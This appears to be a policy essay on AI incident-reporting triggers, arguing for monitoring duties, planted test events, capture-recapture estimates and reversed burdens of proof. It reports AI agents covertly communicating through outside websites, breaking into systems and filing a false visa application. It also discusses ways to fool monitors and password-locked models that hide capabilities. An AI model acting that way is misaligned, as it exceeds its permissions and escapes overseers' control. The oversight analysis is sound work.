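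A whistleblower whose reward is a share of the penalty may also gain by waiting for the offence to grow. The Securities and Exchange Commission can reduce the reward of a whistleblower who delayed unreasonably or took part in the violation. An AI program could use similar rules and pay only once for each underlying fault, so that nobody earns more by leaving it unrepaired.

If the reward goes to the developer, its size is also hard to set. A $25,000 bounty would have little effect on the developer, since it is one two-thousandth of the cost of the $50 million safeguard in the example. With a $250 million penalty for concealment, the reward must exceed $32.25 million per reported incident to make monitoring worthwhile for the developer. But if the reward exceeds $50 million, the developer profits from each incident it reports.

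A regulator would struggle to set a payment between those limits, because it wouldn't know exactly what a pause costs each developer. If it paid every developer $35 million per reported incident, one whose pause cost $25 million would make $10 million from each report and have a reason to let incidents happen. A developer whose pause cost $80 million would still prefer not to look for incidents.

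Paying for monitoring instead of reports avoids rewarding incidents. In the example, monitoring costs the developer $1 million and has a 0.16 chance of finding an incident, and knowing about an incident leaves the developer $26 million worse off. An unconditional payment of a little over $5.16 million for monitoring would cover both the monitoring cost and this expected loss. On average, this would cost the government the same as paying $32.25 million for each incident reported. But the developer would still bear the full $50 million cost of the safeguard when it found an incident, so it would have a much stronger reason to prevent incidents.

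The government would have to check that the developer had really searched. It could make payment depend on whether the monitors caught test events that an auditor had planted. The auditor would need to choose where to plant them. Otherwise, the developer could be paid for searching only the records where it expected to find nothing.

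## Designing triggers that do not reward ignorance

Paying a developer to monitor for incidents does not change the trigger, since the safeguard still applies only after somebody finds one. Legislators could instead change the trigger so that a developer saves little or nothing by failing to look.

### A duty to look

The most direct change is to make poor detection illegal even if no incident has occurred. A law could require developers to log what their agents do in training, testing and internal use. It could also set how long they keep the logs, how much activity their monitors cover and how often staff search old records for incidents the monitors missed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats the ability to monitor as a condition for accurate reports.

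An auditor can check at any time whether a developer is monitoring for incidents, so a fairly small fine for not monitoring may be enough. In the earlier example with a $250 million penalty for concealment, monitoring and reporting left the developer $5.16 million worse off on average than not monitoring. If the developer were fined for not monitoring only when an incident occurred and outsiders discovered it, which had a 4 per cent chance, the fine would have to exceed $129 million to outweigh that difference. This would be on top of the existing $20 million penalty for not knowing of an incident. If an auditor instead has a 50 per cent chance of noticing that the developer isn't monitoring, an extra fine of a little over $10.3 million is enough, though that is still about ten times California's maximum for a violation of SB 53.

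Arlen and Kraakman compared rules that punish a company for any misconduct with rules that punish it only for neglecting a duty. They found that duty-based rules generally do more to get companies to monitor, investigate and report, because a company that has done its duty isn't punished for what it finds. They also make a company's promise to investigate more believable. But duties are hard to specify and expensive to enforce.

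The retention period matters because companies may discover incidents months after they happen. Anthropic did not find a January break-in until August, and it found a false visa application more than a year after a model had submitted it. If it had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it would have had no record of either. The National Law Review notes that longer retention can conflict with privacy rules and companies' deletion schedules. A law could reduce this conflict by requiring long retention for training and test records, which generally contain less customer data, and shorter retention for conversations with users.

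A company can comply with such a duty on paper only. According to *Organizational Misconduct*, an article on American corporate law, courts and agencies typically judge a company's care by whether it had internal structures "ostensibly designed" to detect wrongdoing. American banks, for example, must monitor transactions for signs of money laundering. Federal prosecutors found that between 2009 and 2014, U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its software produced to suit the number of staff available to review them. When the bank tested transactions just below the cut-off, it found that many of them were suspicious too, and it then stopped the tests. The bank paid more than $600 million in 2018 to settle the case, so authorities can enforce a duty to look, but in this case the problem had already lasted for years.

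A developer can also run good monitors and respond poorly to their alerts. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. A duty to look therefore needs to cover who reviews an alert and how quickly it reaches someone with the authority to stop the work.

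### Measuring what the monitors miss

A regulator can also measure what share of incidents a developer's monitors catch, for example by planting test events. An auditor might have a harmless agent connect to a server the auditor controls, without warning the staff who watch for such connections. If the monitors catch 16 of 20 planted events, the best estimate of their detection rate is 80 per cent, though with so few events the true rate could plausibly be between 56 and 94 per cent.

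Airports use the same method when their X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags. The voluntary practices that American agencies published in October 2026 also partly adopt it. They advise developers to attack their own monitors to find weaknesses and to set "canaries", traps that raise an alarm if an agent goes outside its permitted area.

Anthropic reported that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when tested on real incidents, and that the filters that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three main incidents. These results probably overstate how well the monitors work, since Anthropic already knew what the incidents looked like. Tests with planted events also overstate performance if those events are easier to spot than real ones.

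Staff can cheat by finding out about the tests in advance. In 2006 an official at the US agency that runs airport screening e-mailed airports a warning about undercover testers that described them. An AI developer could tune its monitors to recognise an auditor's favourite tests. It could also train the model until the monitors stop raising alarms, without making the model behave any better. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising a model for its visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor. An auditor should therefore vary the planted events and include some that monitors can detect only from the agent's actions, not from its written plans.

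The other way to estimate the share of real incidents a developer finds is to compare its list with an outsider's. Suppose a developer finds 30 incidents in a year's records, an outside search of the same records finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50, so the developer found about 60 per cent. The two lists together contain 38 different incidents, so both searches missed about 12. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by catching and marking some, then counting the marked fish in a second catch.

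The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that an incident the developer found is just as likely as any other to be on the outsiders' list. This is rarely quite true, because both searches tend to find the obvious incidents. The estimated total is then too low, so the developer looks better at detection than it is. In an extreme case, there might be another 50 incidents of a kind that neither search can recognise. The estimate would still be 50, but the true total would be 100 and the developer would have found only 30 per cent of them.

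Chance can also shift the estimate a lot when the numbers are this small. An overlap of 9 would give an estimate of 67 incidents, and an overlap of 15 would give 40. The estimate is too high if the searches concentrate on different parts of the records, because they then find too few of the same incidents.

Shared blind spots are a serious risk for AI because developers use their own models to read transcripts. Claude, for example, reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan had flagged, and the same misleading reasoning might fool an outside search that also used Claude. The October practices recommend checking important facts with models from a different family. This would help, though models from different companies may still share some weaknesses.

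Outside searches also depend on what the developer hands over. Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, worked from datasets that OpenAI supplied, including about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly from a single week. Its unpaid review helped explain what the agents did, but it couldn't show how many incidents OpenAI had missed elsewhere. Anthropic's agreement with METR is better suited to finding missed incidents because it covers transcripts from outside the period of the known ones.

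Researchers who search the public internet are more independent but can see only part of the problem. In September 2026, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that six independent investigations and data reviewed by the news agency pointed to more than ten previously undisclosed websites that OpenAI's agents had used for unauthorised communication. Fortune (2026) reported that one group found agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. These searches show that the known list was incomplete, but they can't support a reliable estimate of the total because they couldn't detect incidents that stayed inside OpenAI's network.

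A developer could manipulate the comparison by adding the outsiders' findings to its own list, so both sides should submit their lists before either sees the other's. They also need to agree on what counts as one incident. Anthropic treated four test runs that attacked the same company as one incident, which is reasonable, but another developer might count them as four.

### Restrictions that apply until the developer shows it is looking

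Normally a developer can carry on until somebody shows that an incident has occurred. A law could reverse this burden of proof by applying the safeguard, or a milder form of it, from the start and having the regulator lift it once the developer produced evidence of adequate monitoring. A developer that chose not to look for incidents would then remain under the safeguard.

American nuclear plants follow a rule of this kind. Their licences specify which safety equipment has to work while the reactor is running and how often operators must test it. Operators who miss a test generally have to treat the equipment as broken, which can force them to shut down the reactor even if nothing suggests a fault. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that this was too strict, because most late tests showed that the equipment worked. It gave plants up to 24 hours to do a missed test and later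 extended the period in many cases.

The starting restriction can be much lighter than the safeguard that follows an incident. In the example, if the restriction doesn't itself prevent incidents, it only has to cost the developer more than $5.16 million to make monitoring worthwhile, about a tenth of the cost of the full safeguard. Keeping agents off the open internet might be enough. The regulator would have to lift the restriction in return for good monitoring, not for a clean record, because developers who had to show that they had found no incidents would do best with a search that looked thorough and found nothing.

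A deposit could create a similar incentive. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers could pay money before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. A regulator could tie each refund to the monitors' performance on planted events. This would cost a careful developer only the temporary use of its money, but unlike a restriction, it would not protect anyone while monitoring was still poor.

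The main objection to reversing the burden is that careful and careless developers both start under the restriction, and even a company with excellent monitors may lose weeks proving it. Small companies would suffer most if assembling the evidence costs about the same for everyone. Careful developers do get out of the restriction sooner, and a regulator could avoid repeating the whole process for each model by giving approval that lasts until something important changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

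How much this burdens careful developers depends on how quickly the regulator works. If each review takes six weeks and the regulator has one team, the last of five developers in the queue will wait 30 weeks. Some proposals protect developers from such delays. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, discusses a framework under which a government body must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and a developer may release its model if the evaluation isn't finished by a deadline. An understaffed agency would check very little under this framework, whereas under a reversed burden it would delay every developer, which would at least give companies a reason to ask Congress to fund it properly.

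Developers could still press for exemptions, as FirstEnergy did when it persuaded the NRC to let Davis-Besse run past the inspection deadline. The evidence of monitoring may also be weak. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of confidence an audit could offer. They say only the highest would rule out significant deception by the company, and they don't think the top two are feasible yet. For now, reversing the burden is easiest to justify for the riskiest work, such as testing agents' hacking skills, where a few weeks' delay would do little harm compared with another break-in.

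### Small steps and suspiciously low counts

When a single threshold triggers expensive safeguards, a developer has most to gain from overlooking the incident that would cross it. A graded system would start with small steps, such as longer log retention, closer monitoring or loss of internet access for one type of test, and reserve a general pause for severe or repeated incidents. The refining industry's tiered indicators and the NRC's colour ratings work similarly.

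The earlier calculation suggests that the first steps should cost less than about $9.7 million. Above that, monitoring doesn't pay if the safeguard costs the same however the incident comes to light. Keeping certain agents offline for a month might cost less than that, but a general pause wouldn't.

Graded steps also give staff something to do when they are unsure. OpenAI's staff apparently had to decide on 27 June whether an alert justified stopping an evaluation. If their instructions had also given them the option of isolating the agents involved and getting a senior review within a day, they might have chosen it. This is speculation, but people are generally more willing to take a small precaution than a drastic one.

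When safeguards increase with severity, a developer can avoid the stricter ones by describing a serious incident as minor or splitting a large incident into several small ones. Agreed definitions make this harder. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues that workable triggers first require standard categories of harm and measurable scales of severity. Reporting deadlines can follow the same scale. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

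Letting minor reports add up to a pause also brings back some of the incentive to avoid detecting incidents. If five minor reports lead to a $50 million pause, a developer may treat each report as costing $10 million, which is just over the limit. To avoid this, a regulator could stop counting a minor incident towards the pause once the developer has fixed the fault that caused it. A repeat of the same fault would then count for more, as it does under the EPA's Audit Policy.

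Any threshold based on the number of incidents should account for how much a developer uses its agents. Otherwise, the largest company will reach it first even if its systems are the safest. But the incident rate can vary enormously depending on which runs are counted. In Anthropic's first search, about one run in 23,500 involved a serious incident. Its wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and found seven such runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is lower mainly because most of those transcripts came from activities in which a break-in was much less likely. A developer could therefore lower its rate by running millions of trivial tasks. Counting only runs in which an agent could have reached an outside system would make this harder.

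Even a fair rate rewards poor detection, so a regulator should also examine implausibly low counts. Suppose developers with similar systems and use report an average of five incidents a year. If incidents occur at random, a developer with the same safety record and monitoring would report none in less than 1 per cent of years. A developer that reports none may simply be safer, but the regulator has good reason to plant some test events or search a sample of the developer's logs before praising it. The regulator could also compare the developer's reports with independent incident databases.

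Developers could file enough trivial reports to make their totals look normal, so the regulator needs to check the mix of severities as well as the total. The rail industry's reviewers noticed that Network Rail was reporting too few minor injuries for its number of major ones. Comparing developers with each other fails if none of them looks for incidents, because a low count then seems ordinary. An auditor can avoid this problem by planting events, because the auditor then knows how many there were to find.

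### Reports that can't set off a safeguard

A law could build the split between a collector and a regulator into the trigger by creating two kinds of report. Learning reports would describe near misses and minor faults, and nobody could use them to impose a safeguard. Reports on a short list of severe events would go to an authority with the power to impose one. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, similarly separates a continuing exchange of safety knowledge from formal notification of a government body.

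The list of severe events that trigger a pause should rely on facts a developer can establish quickly, such as whether an agent entered somebody else's system without permission. California's test of a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe leaves much more room for argument. If the list is clear, staff who find a smaller problem know that describing it won't lead to a pause.

Learning reports would also need protection in court. Trout and colleagues find evidence from cyber insurance that companies trying to limit their liability may turn to lawyers before safety engineers, and that they suppress investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

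To encourage developers to contribute, Kolt and colleagues propose that only those that share safety information should receive it from others. Developers would send reports of harm and near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts, but would share commercially sensitive details of training only with governments. However, a developer that never looks for incidents could still qualify by sharing other safety information.

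*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents that cause harm, while some policymakers want to require reports of every incident and near miss. The paper warns that a wider duty may burden both companies and authorities, particularly if people have to read each report. Much of the disagreement eases if the law separates the duty to report from the consequence, so that a developer could have to report a near miss without facing any safeguard as a result. On those terms, near misses mostly belong in the learning channel, because they are numerous and most useful when engineers describe them frankly.

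Some near misses are too serious for that. The October practices define a near miss as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident. This could include an agent that came within one step of entering a hospital's network and might try again tomorrow.

The case of OpenAI's message board shows what can go wrong when a warning doesn't reach people who can act on it. An agent left the first note on 12 May. In late May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents using the board and accessing the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the company's response in early July didn't recognize the importance of this. The attack on Hugging Face began about six weeks after the internal team saw the activity. The warning didn't go through a protected channel, but the same thing could have happened if it had. If OpenAI had filed a learning report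 in May, other developers could have checked their own systems, but a regulator that saw the report would have had no power to intervene.

Three measures could reduce this loss. The collector could quickly send every developer an anonymous warning, which would also reach the leaders of the company that filed the report. The law could protect the report but not the event, so that a regulator could still act if it learned the same facts from another source. The law could also let the collector pass on reports of a danger that is severe and still present, as NASA does with reports of accidents and crimes.

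A developer that thinks this last exception might apply will be slower to report, so the exception should be narrow and depend on whether the danger continues. A developer that had already isolated the agents and repaired the fault would keep its protection, which gives it a reason to act before it reports. The collector should also check a sample of learning reports for severe events that developers put in the wrong channel.

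### Weak tests under capability triggers

Capability triggers face a similar problem, because a weak test may not reveal a dangerous ability. Suppose a safeguard applies once a model solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks, and the model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task on each attempt. It will score about 30 per cent if it gets one attempt at each task, but about 83 per cent if it gets five independent attempts. Better tools, more time or some extra training could raise the score further, and the developer usually decides how much of each to allow.

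Outsiders often can't tell how hard a developer looked for incidents. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information.

Most of the remedies also apply to capability tests. A law could set a minimum number of attempts and require testers to give the model the tools that a capable attacker would have. Auditors could also give a developer's testers a model with a hidden capability and see whether they find it. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough.

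Anthropic has applied a form of reversed burden of proof to itself. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with biological and similar weapons, though it hadn't established that the model had. This is a useful precedent, but Anthropic chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided what would count as ruling the danger out.

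A regulator that orders a new test still needs testers who are as good as the developer's at drawing out the model's full capabilities, and the model may have been on sale for months by the time they run it.

Even tests run in good faith can miss a danger that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of the misbehaviour in its 2026 break-ins. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and was impossible to solve within the permitted limits. It built one after finding the incidents. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of the runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. Anthropic could design that test only because it had searched its old records, so a developer that avoids finding incidents will probably also run weaker capability tests.
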